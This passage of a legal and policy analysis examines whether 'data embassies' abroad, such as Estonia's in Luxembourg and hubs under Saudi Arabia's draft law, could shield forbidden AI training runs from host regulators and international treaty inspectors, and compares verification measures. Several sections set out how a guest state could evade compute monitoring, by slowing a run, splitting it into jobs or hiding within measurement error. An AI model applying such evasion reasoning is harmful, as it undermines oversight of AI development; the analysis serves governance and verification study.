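### Saudi Arabia's reserve powers

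Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would leave the host state with wider powers than Luxembourg kept. The kingdom has no AI-specific law, and the draft would not regulate AI models, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. A Saudi inspector would therefore probably rely on cybersecurity or data rules, or on the draft's reserve powers.

| | Estonia's agreement | Saudi draft, Private Hub |
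|---|---|---|
| Emergency entry | Fire or other emergencies that need immediate action and could endanger safety | Critical threats such as fire or national emergencies, according to O'Connell |
| Security reservation | None | Nothing in the law may prejudice the kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty |
| Host's power to terminate | By written notice, for any reason | By the Council of Ministers or its delegate, to protect safety, national security and sovereignty, or after diplomatic relations end |
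| Protection after termination begins | 24 months from notice, then return of archives and equipment to Estonia | 120 days or longer, according to Pinsent Masons; the period in the bilateral agreement, according to Al Tamimi |

The phrase "national emergencies" in O'Connell could cover more than the Estonian clause does, because a government can often declare a national emergency on its own judgment. A suspected training run that threatened Saudi security might qualify even if nobody at the site was in danger.

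The security reservation that Pinsent Masons describes looks even more powerful. If no immunity may prejudice national security, a Saudi official could claim that every immunity lapses whenever security is at stake. But the reservation would be part of a Saudi statute, and the guest's rights under international law would come from its bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. If that agreement promised inviolability without repeating the reservation, Saudi Arabia could not use its own statute to excuse an entry. Saudi negotiators would therefore want to include the reservation in each agreement, and guests would want to leave it out.

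The termination power has the same limitation. The Council of Ministers could end the arrangement under Saudi law without proving misuse or going to a tribunal, but the bilateral agreement would determine whether doing so was lawful towards the guest.

The law firms also disagree about how long protection would last after termination. Pinsent Masons says 120 days for hubs in general, which the termination notice can extend. Al Tamimi reads the 120 days as applying to Virtual Hubs, and says that Private and Extended Hubs would keep their privileges for the period set in the bilateral agreement. Reed Smith, a third firm, supports Al Tamimi's distinction, since it says the period is either an agreed one or up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub.

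On either reading, a guest could finish a substantial training run before it lost protection. In 120 days, the hypothetical site could perform about 7.5 × 10^26 calculations, or 75 times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A guest that negotiated a two-year period, as Estonia did, could perform six times as many.

### Refusing protection at the outset

A host state has more control before it grants protection. French judges were investigating the vice-president of Equatorial Guinea, the president's son, for laundering public money, and they wanted to search and seize a mansion on avenue Foch in Paris. In October 2011, Equatorial Guinea told France that the building belonged to its embassy. France rejected the claim a week later and continued to reject it, and the dispute went to the International Court of Justice.

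In *Immunities and Criminal Proceedings (Equatorial Guinea v. France)* (2020), the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to seven that a mansion France had searched had never become embassy premises. A state cannot give a building embassy status if the host objects, provided the objection is timely and neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. The court accepted that France's objection met these conditions, so the searches had not violated the Vienna Convention.

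The seven dissenting votes show that the rule was controversial for embassies. A host state is in a stronger position with a data embassy, because it has no duty to accept one and can refuse for any reason or agree only on conditions.

The judgment is of little use to a host that has already agreed to a data embassy, because France had never accepted the mansion as an embassy, whereas Luxembourg signed a treaty and supplied the room. If a guest later wanted to turn a small backup site into an AI training centre, the host could refuse to provide more space or to approve the new equipment. But once it had accepted the accelerators, it could hardly argue that the site had never qualified for protection.

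### Hubs that a company runs

The host deals only with another government when the guest state runs the site, but with an Extended Hub it would also deal with a company. According to Reed Smith, the operator would need an agreement with the Saudi authority in charge of hubs, separate from the guest state's agreement, so the host would have obligations to enforce directly against the company. Al Tamimi adds that operators remain subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless they have a specific exemption. A Saudi regulator could therefore inspect the operator's head office in Riyadh even if the guest state's protection kept the regulator out of the machine hall.

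The operator may be one of the host state's own companies. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, wants foreign governments to house their data in "digital embassies" on its infrastructure, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). If one of these sites were in the United Arab Emirates, the authorities could regulate G42's staff and other business there in the usual way. A hosting agreement could protect the site without protecting the rest of the company.

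CMS lists no immunities for a Virtual Hub, so a Saudi inspector could probably enter one under ordinary law and count the accelerators. Reading a customer's files would be harder, because they fall under the jurisdiction of the customer's home state.

Under the draft quoted by Pinsent Masons, Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably considered that the hosting or processing could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". This power is wider than the emergency clauses because it does not require immediate danger and also covers harm abroad. An undeclared training run might qualify if the host state could show that the model threatened another country, but a failure to file a report probably would not.

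### The result for the hypothetical site

In the hypothetical case, the hosting agreement copies Estonia's clauses, so the host's AI regulator needs the guest's approval to enter if the host provided the hall. A customs officer or a police officer with a warrant would need the same approval. The suspected training run is not an emergency, and the clause on misuse does not lift the ban on entry even if the run breaches it.

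If the guest had instead rented the hall from a private data-centre company, the regulator could enter under the host's ordinary law, because the copied clauses protect only space that the host provides.

If the host did provide the hall, the cloud company that operates the machines would be the easiest party for the host to pressure. The host could fine the company for failing to report a training run, or restrict its business elsewhere in the country. That might persuade the company to ask the guest to approve a visit, but the company could not approve one itself.

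Suppose the regulator asks to enter on the day a run of 10^27 calculations begins, and the guest refuses. Even if the host requested arbitration and gave notice of termination that same day, the tribunal might lack a member three months later. The run would finish after 160 days. The agreement would end after two years, and the guest could then take home machines and logs that no one from the host state had examined.

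## Whether international inspectors are shut out

International inspectors could enter a data embassy only if both the host state and the guest state had agreed to let them in. The ban on entry in Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg does not mention international inspectors, but no clause admits them, and Luxembourg has promised to guard the premises against intruders. Both states could give their consent by joining an AI agreement that provides for inspections. If only the host joined, its duty to give the other members access would conflict with its duty to protect the guest's premises.

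### The words "of Luxembourg"

In the text before the Chambre des Députés, Article 3(2) bars officials and others who exercise public authority "of Luxembourg". An inspector from an international body does not exercise Luxembourg's authority. The best argument for admitting such an inspector is that the two governments chose whom to bar and did not bar anyone else. Luxembourg's later agreement with Monaco supports this argument because it requires Monaco's consent for officials of foreign bodies as well. If a ban on Luxembourg's officials already covered foreign ones, that agreement would not have needed to mention them separately.

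But Luxembourg returned to the narrower wording less than a year after signing with Monaco. Its agreement with the ICRC, which Raab-Gray and Marelli quote, bars only officials "of Luxembourg". The ICRC needs confidentiality, so it is very unlikely to have meant to leave its servers open to every other government. The Vienna Convention also names only the host state's agents, but that wording does not permit French police to enter the Estonian embassy in Luxembourg.

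Estonia could also rely on Article 3(1), which makes the premises inviolable without specifying against whom. The agreement does not bind the inspectorate, so if an inspector entered, the breach would be Luxembourg's for letting her in, because Article 4 obliges it to protect the premises against "any intrusion". Raab-Gray and Marelli likewise describe inviolability as including a duty to protect against certain interference by third parties.

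Luxembourg would struggle to persuade arbitrators that someone it has invited may enter the data centre without Estonia's authorisation, even if it argued that an invited person is not an intruder. Its own foreign ministry told parliament in a memorandum that nobody may enter without that authorisation, which goes further than Article 3(2). Luxembourg would face this difficulty even though the memorandum is not part of the treaty and Estonia did not write it.

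Luxembourg has a better argument based on Article 4, which sets the standard of protection at what Luxembourg itself receives. If the inspectorate regularly visited Luxembourg's government data centres, Luxembourg could say that it was treating Estonia's room no worse than its own. The comparison is more direct in the ICRC's version, which refers to Luxembourg's "own data centres". Estonia would answer that the standard covers how well the host guards a building, not whom it invites in. Estonia's answer is more convincing, because otherwise Luxembourg could remove Estonia's protection by agreeing to inspections of its own data centres.

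### Two consents and an escort

Even if Article 3(2) does not bar inspectors, they need a legal basis for entering. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The same principle applies to an international body. Inspectors therefore need the host state's permission to inspect in the country and the guest state's permission to enter the room.

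Inspectors would need permission from both states. Luxembourg promised the inviolability to Estonia, so only Estonia can relax it. But Luxembourg controls its own borders, and Article 2(3) obliges it to give access to Estonia's authorised representative, but not to inspectors whom Estonia invites. Luxembourg could therefore refuse them entry to the country. A host state might do so because other customers keep machines in the same building, or because it suspected the inspectors of spying.

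Under Article 3(2), host officials who escort the inspectors into a data embassy also need Estonia's approval. Governments commonly send their own officials with international inspectors, partly to protect secrets and partly to see what the inspectors do. Estonia could approve the inspectors and refuse the escorts, who would then have to rely on someone else's account of the visit.

A Luxembourg engineer on loan to the inspectorate would be a harder case. During the visit she would exercise the inspectorate's authority, not Luxembourg's, so the ban arguably would not apply to her. But she would take what she had learned back to her ministry, so a careful guest state would approve inspectors by name.

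### Which states have joined the AI agreement

An AI treaty could give both permissions in advance, depending on which of the two states had joined it and which of them it required to provide access.

| Host | Guest | Who owes the inspectors access | What could still keep them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | Joined | The host, and the guest if the agreement covers its sites abroad | A dispute over which treaty prevails, or a refusal in breach of the agreement |
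| Joined | Not joined | The host only | The host's promise of inviolability to the guest |
| Not joined | Joined | The guest only, if the agreement covers its sites abroad | The host's control of its own territory |
| Not joined | Not joined | Nobody | Either state's refusal |

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require members to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. In the hypothetical case, a single rack of 72 accelerators would exceed that threshold, so all 1,000 racks would have to be declared. Scher and colleagues say the political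 will for such a treaty does not yet exist, but its clauses show where a data embassy would cause problems.

#### Both states have joined

If the AI agreement came after the hosting agreement, the guest could not rely on inviolability to block an inspection that the AI agreement required. Under Article 30 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when all the parties to an earlier treaty also join a later one on the same subject, the earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible with the later one.

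The guest could object that a treaty on hosting data and a treaty on AI have different subjects. But a study group of the International Law Commission took a broad view in 2006, treating two treaties as having the same subject when they point a state in different directions on the same matter. The guest could argue more strongly that a clause protecting one room is more specific than a clause opening data centres in general. A tribunal might decide that the general duty left special protections in place, much as it would hesitate to find that a treaty on factory inspections had opened embassies to inspectors. The drafters could prevent this dispute by mentioning data embassies in the AI agreement.

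The host and the guest could not escape inspections by signing a hosting agreement after they had joined the AI agreement. The later promise of inviolability would prevail between the two of them, but the other members of the AI agreement would not have accepted it, and under Article 34 of the 1969 convention a treaty cannot take away their rights without their consent. Article 41 also forbids two members of a larger treaty to change it between themselves in a way that harms the others' rights.

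Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the country where the suspected site stands must grant access within 24 hours. For a data embassy, this is the host. "The Party being inspected" must also approve the individual inspectors, but the draft does not specify whether that means the host or the guest. If it means the guest, the guest could reject names until the deadline had passed. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each member's territory, so a country that hosted many data embassies would have a single allowance covering both its own sites and those of its guests.

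A guest state that had joined the agreement could still refuse to admit inspectors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could presume a violation from such a refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and could make the refusal itself a violation. This would give a guest state with nothing to hide a strong reason to cooperate, but one that was training a forbidden model might still refuse because it would rather be suspected of a violation than have it proven.

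#### Only the host has joined

Here the host has conflicting obligations under two treaties. Article 30 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that when one state has joined both treaties and another has joined only one, the treaty they share governs their relations. The host therefore remains bound by both obligations and is responsible for breaching whichever one it chooses not to fulfil.

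Scher and colleagues' draft would give the host 24 hours to grant access, but a host bound by a copy of Estonia's agreement would need 24 months to end the guest's protection lawfully. The site in the hypothetical case could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 calculations in less than four hours and complete six runs of that size within those 24 hours.

The host would probably weigh the penalties. The guest could take it to arbitration for admitting inspectors, while the draft's governing council could respond to a refusal by calling for sanctions or requiring the host to give up AI hardware. Most hosts would fear the council more. But a country that had built an industry on promising protection might hesitate to let inspectors into one guest's data embassy, since its other customers would notice.

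The draft would force the choice before anyone suspected a secret run. Members would have 120 days from its entry into force to move all large clusters into declared sites, which must accept continuous monitoring. A host could not meet that deadline if a guest's racks stayed closed to monitoring. If monitoring proved inadequate, the accelerators would have to be switched off, but Article 2 of Estonia's agreement obliges the host to provide the premises in full working condition. Only members could own or operate hardware on this scale. Non-members could rent monitored computing in member states, but a guest outside the treaty could not keep a closed hall of its own.

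#### Only the guest has joined

The draft forbids each member to conduct training runs above the limit, so the ban would still apply to a member operating as a guest in a non-member country. The host would have no duty to admit inspectors, however, because that duty falls on the country where the site stands, and the host has not joined. A guest could therefore avoid inspection by placing its accelerators in a state outside the treaty. The draft partly prevents this through a presumption against selling or transferring AI chips to non-members, but chips already in the host country before the treaty took effect would remain there.

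An honest guest state might want the inspectors to come. It could let them into the data embassy and give them its decryption keys, but it would have to ask the host state to admit them to the country. If it brought them in on tourist visas, the inspection would violate the host's sovereignty even though the guest had consented.

#### Neither state has joined

The AI agreement gives the inspectorate no rights against either state. The agreement's members could ask for a voluntary visit, impose their own trade restrictions or gather intelligence from a distance. Scher and colleagues would also have members authorise one another, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack dangerous AI projects, including those in non-member states. Their draft lists an appeal to the UN Security Council among the steps to try first. Such an authorisation could stop members from complaining about each other's attacks,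 but it could not make an attack lawful against a state that had never accepted it. The UN Charter protects that state from the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

### When the Security Council can override both states

The UN Security Council could open a data embassy to inspectors through a binding decision, without the consent of either the host or the guest. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions under Article 25 of the Charter. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over those under any other international agreement, and the 1969 convention's rules on conflicting treaties are subject to that priority. If the Council ordered the host to admit inspectors, the host could do so without being liable to the guest for breaching the hosting agreement.

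Libya tested this priority in 1992, after Britain and the United States demanded the surrender of two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. Libya argued that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft allowed it to prosecute them at home. The Security Council then ordered Libya to comply. The International Court of Justice declined to order interim measures protecting Libya, because at first view the Council's decision appeared to prevail over the treaty.

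In November 2002, the UN Security Council also required Iraq to give UN weapons inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any building, equipment or records they wished to inspect. That order concerned Iraq's own sites. In an order to inspect a data embassy, the Council would do best to name both the host and guest states, because the host controls the building and the guest holds the keys to the data.

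The Council would normally find a threat to the peace under Chapter VII of the Charter before issuing such an order. It has wide discretion, and could treat an undeclared training run as a threat if enough members feared the model. A resolution that "decides" that states must admit inspectors binds them, but one that "urges" cooperation probably does not, and would leave the hosting agreement intact. A general order to cooperate with the inspectorate might not be enough either, because a court could doubt that the Council meant to set aside inviolability without mentioning it.

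The veto is the more serious limit. A decision of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A permanent member may vote on a Chapter VII measure even when the measure concerns its own conduct, so it could block an inspection of its own data embassy, of an ally's, or of a site that one of its companies operated. Because the countries with the most AI computing are permanent members, the Council would be least able to act against the most important guest states.

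Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a challenge inspection, which members request when they suspect a particular site, would need the agreement of every state on the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China. Either could block an inspection in the council and then veto a Security Council order for the same inspection.

### The European Commission as an outside regulator

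The European Commission already has powers over AI companies in EU countries, even though those countries' governments do not control the Commission. Luxembourg and Estonia both accepted its authority by joining the EU, so they resemble a host and guest state that have both joined an AI agreement. The Commission has two relevant powers, and they allow it to do different things at a data embassy.

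Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, when documents from the provider (the company or body that supplies the model) do not settle whether the provider has obeyed the Act. The office may also investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can request access to the model through a software interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The provider, not the state where the servers are located, must give this access.

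Detailed rules followed in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows requests for the model's weights, for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The last item more naturally means a remote login than a visit to the data centre, because the regulation lists it alongside ways of examining software and the article it implements refers to technical means. Neither text expressly allows officials to enter a building. A power to enter by force would normally come with rules on warrants and police help, and these texts have none.

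If a guest state refused to let the provider share what was on the machines, the Commission could still press the provider. The regulation requires providers to ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously hinders an evaluation, which might include constraints accepted from a guest. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for refusing access. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market. These measures would worry a company that sold a chatbot in Europe, but not a government that had trained a model for its own intelligence service, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for national security.

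The Commission gained a separate power to enter buildings through the amendments in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lets AI Office officials enter business premises in the EU, copy data on any medium and seal rooms during an inspection. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. A national judge may check whether the use of force would be arbitrary or excessive, but may not question the need for the inspection.

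This power covers AI systems rather than general-purpose models as such. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office's new responsibilities cover systems built on a model from the same company or group, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for law enforcement, border management and the courts, among others. A guest state's own computing would often fall within these exceptions.

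The premises must also belong to an "operator", which in the AI Act means a business or public body that supplies, imports or uses an AI system. A cloud company that only runs the machines would not qualify. A developer that rented racks and sold its chatbot in the EU would qualify, but the premises would still belong to the guest, not the developer. The Commission would have to argue that the developer's machines were "property" it could enter to inspect, which stretches the meaning of the word.

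Suppose the Commission won that argument at the Estonian site. Article 3(2) would not expressly bar its officials, because they are not officials "of Luxembourg", but it would bar the Luxembourg police whom EU law required to help them. Under Article 8, EU law is part of the law governing the agreement, so arbitrators should read unclear clauses consistently with the AI Act. Where they could not, EU law would prevail between the two states, and Luxembourg could send the police. But Article 8 creates no inspection power, so Estonia could still contest whether the AI Act covered the room. It could also cite the EU treaties, which allow a member state to withhold information when disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

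Monaco is not in the EU, so a similar inspection of its data embassy in Luxembourg would bring Luxembourg's obligations under two treaties into conflict. The foreign bodies whose officials need Monaco's consent to enter probably include the Commission. EU law could oblige Luxembourg to help the officials enter, while Monaco could hold Luxembourg to its 2021 promise to keep them out without that consent. The EU treaties make an allowance for agreements that a member signed with non-EU countries before it joined, but Luxembourg was a founding member and signed with Monaco more than sixty years later.

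## Which verification measures the clauses block, and which work from outside

Under Estonia's clauses, inspectors need the guest's approval to enter the machine room. The clauses on equipment, archives and communications still apply after they are admitted, so a guest could let inspectors count its accelerators but refuse to show them any files. Interviews and outside observation do not require entry, but outside observation reveals much less about what the machines compute.

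Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a guest declares took place, that it complied with the rules, that the known machines did no other large job, and that there is no large hidden site. Most measures help with only one or two of these checks.

### Counting machines and checking the building

To count accelerators, inspectors compare the identity numbers on a random sample of machines with a register that the guest or the operator has filed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have this working in less than a year. A small sample will catch a large discrepancy. If the guest in the hypothetical case had moved 5,000 of its 72,000 accelerators to a secret site, a check of 60 chosen at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. But ordinary serial numbers are easy to forge, so the inspectors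 might also have to test some machines.

Article 3 of the Estonian agreement blocks the count because inspectors would have to enter the data centre. Once inside, they would face no further obstacle, since the equipment's immunity does not stop them from reading labels.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also checks buildings against their declared designs, partly by visiting during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres to rule out hidden rooms of undeclared machines. A host that supplies the hall, as Luxembourg does, has the floor plans and can show inspectors the empty hall before the guest takes it over. After that, inspectors need the guest's approval to look for alterations in the protected hall but can still walk around the rest of the building.

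### Cameras, sensors and taps

A count may be out of date soon after the inspectors leave. Cameras in tamper-evident housings, which the IAEA already uses, can show whether anyone has since added, removed or altered machines. The cameras record nothing about the computing. Someone has to return to examine the housings, so the guest's approval must cover repeated visits. The footage would probably not become part of the guest's archives, because Article 6 protects what the guest stores and the inspectorate would store the footage.

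A power sensor measures how hard the machines are working. Inspectors compare the reading with the electricity that the declared jobs should have used. The hypothetical site would need 1,000 sensors at one per rack, or 72,000 at one per accelerator, which would be more precise. Power readings are neither stored guest data nor communications, so after entry only the equipment clause matters. Article 5 would stop a court from ordering the guest to fit sensors to its own machines. The ICRC's broader definition of equipment, which Raab-Gray and Marelli quote, also includes power distribution units, where such sensors would naturally be attached.

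A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual accelerators. Inspectors then check whether the sample fits the guest's declared work. According to Baker and colleagues, capturing all traffic between accelerators would require changing hardware that is often packaged with the chips. Inspectors also need unencrypted traffic or the decryption keys, but Article 6 entitles the guest to use any encryption. Traffic between racks may include pieces of stored files, so a tap can fall under the archives clause as well as the communications clause.

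Another measure limits the connections between machines and leaves their contents private. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing accelerators into small groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The slow links can carry a chatbot's text, but not the corrections that accelerators must constantly exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors don't need access to code, and the technology largely exists. If each 72-accelerator rack at the hypothetical site became a separate group, one rack would need more than four years to perform 10^25 calculations, which the whole site can do in about 39 hours.

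Slow links could also hamper permitted services that handle images or video. Article 6 forbids restricting the "communications of the premises", and a guest could object that slow links do this, though connections between racks in one room may not count as such communications. Inspectors would also need cameras or return visits to check that nobody had restored the fast links.

### Logs and repeated computations

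Reading logs is the most direct way to learn what the machines did. A simple log lists each job, its size and whether it trained a model or ran a finished one. A full training record also includes the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at different points in the run. The archives clause covers both kinds if the guest stored them at the site, but it does not cover copies that an operator keeps elsewhere.

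A log contains only what someone chose to record. The guest could disguise one forbidden run as several small jobs, each continuing from the weights the previous one produced. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest that every run start from random weights that the inspectors can reproduce.

Inspectors can test a full record by repeating parts of the work. They choose random stretches of the training run, load the weights saved at the start of each stretch and redo the calculations on machines that both sides trust. If the result roughly matches the next saved weights, that part of the record is probably genuine. Baker and colleagues warn that a guest might fabricate records of work it never did, and that detecting this would take further tests.

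Repeating the declared work cannot show that the site did nothing else, so inspectors would also need power readings. If the declared jobs accounted for only 80% of the electricity, the guest would have to explain the other 20%.

The location of the trusted machines affects the legal protection. Inspectors need the guest's data, code and weights to repeat a run, and all of these may count as archives. Because Estonia's clause protects archives only on the premises, the guest would have good reason to insist on testing at the site. Under the ICRC's wording, the data would remain protected at a testing centre elsewhere.

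### Interviews

Inspectors can interview a technician without entering the premises. Estonia's agreement gives staff no personal immunity, so a host court could order the technician to testify. The archives clause would still prevent the court from ordering him to fetch the training log from the premises. International inspectors have no power of their own to compel an answer and would depend on the host's law or the technician's willingness to talk.

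Saudi Arabia's draft law is less favourable to inspectors, because it would offer immunities for the staff of a Private Hub. If a bilateral agreement exempted them from giving evidence, Saudi courts could not compel them to do so. They could still speak voluntarily, although the guest state might punish its own citizens for it when they came home.

Interviews work best when many people know about a project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Few such contributors would need to work at a data embassy. Engineers in the guest's capital can start a training run remotely, and the technicians who replace broken parts on site may not know what the machines are computing. AI may also take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to interview.

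### Measures and protections compared

The table assumes a hosting agreement with Estonia's clauses. Any lead times in years are estimates by Scher and Thiergart (2024), who say they have low confidence in most of their estimates. These lead times start when governments commit serious resources, not in 2024. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the technical problems they had listed were receiving little or no work.

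| Measure | What it shows | Protections it meets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting accelerators | How much computing the site can do | Premises | Less than 1 year |
| Checking the building against its design | Whether there are hidden rooms | Premises, after the guest takes over the hall | IAEA practice at nuclear sites |
| Tamper-evident cameras | Whether anyone has added, removed or altered machines | Premises | IAEA practice at nuclear sites |
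| Power sensors | How hard the machines worked | Premises; equipment, if a court orders the guest to fit them | 1–3 years |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Premises, communications and archives; equipment, if a court orders the guest to fit them | 1–3 years for simple devices; full coverage needs new hardware |
| Slow links between groups of accelerators | That the groups cannot train a large model together | Premises; possibly communications; equipment, if a court orders the change | Possible with existing technology |
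| Reading logs | What the guest or operator recorded | Premises and archives | Less than 1 year |
| Re-running sampled computations | Whether the recorded work took place | Premises and archives | 1–5 years, and up to 6 for a trusted testing centre |
| Interviewing staff | What staff know and are willing to tell, or let slip | None under Estonia's text; staff immunity under the Saudi draft | Available now |

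### Satellite and thermal images

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates the search for hidden accelerators from the monitoring of known ones. Satellites help mainly with the search. The host already knows about a data embassy, so the harder task there is monitoring, and the paper's scheme relies on inspectors with physical access to do it. The paper leaves out legal and sovereignty obstacles, which include inviolability.

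Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. The main clue is the cooling equipment, because large cooling towers are unusual beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 accelerators fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

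Thermal images can help show whether a site is running, since a working data centre stays at a fairly steady temperature day and night. Scher and Thiergart say that neither kind of image is likely to distinguish AI computing from other work. Any state with a satellite can take these images without the host's help, but drones and aircraft need permission to enter the host's airspace.

### Electricity and traffic records

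The host's utilities can also provide a record of electricity consumption over time. A large AI site draws a high and often steady load, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. A load of that size therefore does not show that an unknown building is an AI data centre. At a data embassy, the host already knows what the building is, so the records are more useful, provided the meter does not also cover other tenants.

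The host can probably give an inspectorate the monthly electricity totals. Article 6 does not cover meter readings, because the utility creates them and keeps them off site, and the electricity supply carries no message. National law or the supply contract may make customers' readings confidential, but the host can change its own law. The same reasoning applies to water and cooling records. These mostly repeat the electricity data, because almost all the power turns into heat, but they could reveal an on-site generator that the utility does not meter.

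Detailed readings are more open to challenge. A meter that records every few seconds might show when jobs start and stop, and Article 3 exempts the premises from search without saying that a search requires entry. If the host installs a meter specifically to monitor the guest's computing, the guest could cite two American cases by analogy. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they pointed a thermal imager at it from the street. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city's collection of household electricity readings every 15 minutes was also a search, though a reasonable one. Both cases concerned private homes under the US Constitution and would not bind arbitrators.

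Network traffic records carry a greater legal risk for the host, because Article 6 expressly protects the confidentiality of the site's communications. Sharing only the volume, timing and destination of the traffic might not avoid this problem, because the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects traffic data as well as content on public networks, and arbitrators would have to take EU law into account. The host would have a stronger argument under the narrower reading of the clause, which leaves out a company's commercial traffic. That argument would fail for a ministry's own traffic, and the host might not be able to separate the two without examining both.

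A host government that does not share its records also risks suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states might reasonably expect a host to notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do. If the host stayed silent, those states could suspect it of helping with the violation.

### Sales records and reports from the chips

Sales and customs records can show how many accelerators went into a site and which model they were. These records belong to the seller, the shipper and the host's customs service, so the guest's archives clause does not cover them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch has located facilities holding only 15% of the total, so a record of ownership often does not show where a chip is. Customs forms also cannot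 show what a chip has computed since it arrived.

The guest could agree to verification through the chips themselves. In one design, a chip responds to signals from servers at known locations, and the delay in its response limits how far away it can be. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years to implement. The method is imprecise, so it might not detect a move to another building in the same city. It may also need an internet connection, which Estonia's site was designed to operate without.

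More ambitious designs would have each chip sign a record of the work it performed, or stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence. A licence could arrive on a portable drive, so the site could stay offline. Both designs depend on security features that a guest state would have the machines and the money to attack. Baker and colleagues note that, according to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

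A cheaper approach is to seal each existing accelerator in a case with a small secure processor that monitors it. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and another for production and fitting. Technicians would need physical access to fit the cases, so it would be easiest to do this before the accelerators are delivered to the data embassy. Inspectors would still have to check a random sample in person for tampering, unless the protection disables a chip when someone interferes with it. If a guest agreed to remote reports but refused all visits, the evidence would be weak.

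### Telling training from permitted work

The hypothetical site would be easy to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At the same rate, the site's 72,000 accelerators would draw about 94 megawatts, more than nine times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Customs records could supply the number and model of the machines, so inspectors could estimate the site's capacity without entering.

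They could also set an upper limit on the work it had done. A run of 10^27 calculations would use about 360 gigawatt-hours at that rate. If the utility had supplied only 200 gigawatt-hours since the machines arrived, and satellite and cooling data gave no sign of another power source, the site could not have completed the run. This limit depends on the model of chip, because computing per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. Outside evidence is most convincing when a guest claims to have switched the site off, since an idle data centre uses little power and gives off little heat.

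If the site has used enough electricity for the run, it is much harder to tell whether the run took place. A large training run tends to keep its machines busy around the clock, whereas demand for a public chatbot usually falls at night. But a ministry using a finished model to process millions of old documents could also produce a steady load. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training by slowing it by 20%, for example. The 160-day run at the hypothetical site would then take 200 days, which a determined government might accept.

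The guest could also hide a smaller run in the uncertainty of the measurements. Suppose the inspectors can predict the site's power use to within 10%. That margin is enough to power 7,200 accelerators, which could perform 10^25 calculations in 16 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24, which the accelerators would reach in about 39 hours.

Traffic records might help in two situations. A training run spread across several sites has to send far more data between them than a text chatbot needs to send. A site that claims to serve the public but sends almost nothing out would also attract suspicion. Neither test would detect a training run confined to one building where other machines answered ordinary requests, because the run's traffic would never reach the outside cable.

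Baker and colleagues conclude that broad measurements such as power draw are too coarse to verify rules against particular kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could improve them by reading the code for a permitted job while recording its power use, then watching remotely for departures from that pattern. But the inspector would first have to see the code, which the archives clause protects if the guest has stored it at the site. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues likewise starts with continuing physical access to the chips, because its drafters think reliable monitoring of their use will probably require it.

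## Treaty clauses that grant inspectors access in advance

Inspectors have to enter the data embassy and read its records to find out whether a guest state has trained a forbidden model. The guest state could agree to this in a treaty, years before anyone suspects it of a violation. Arms-control negotiators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s, because many states keep weapons and bases on each other's territory.

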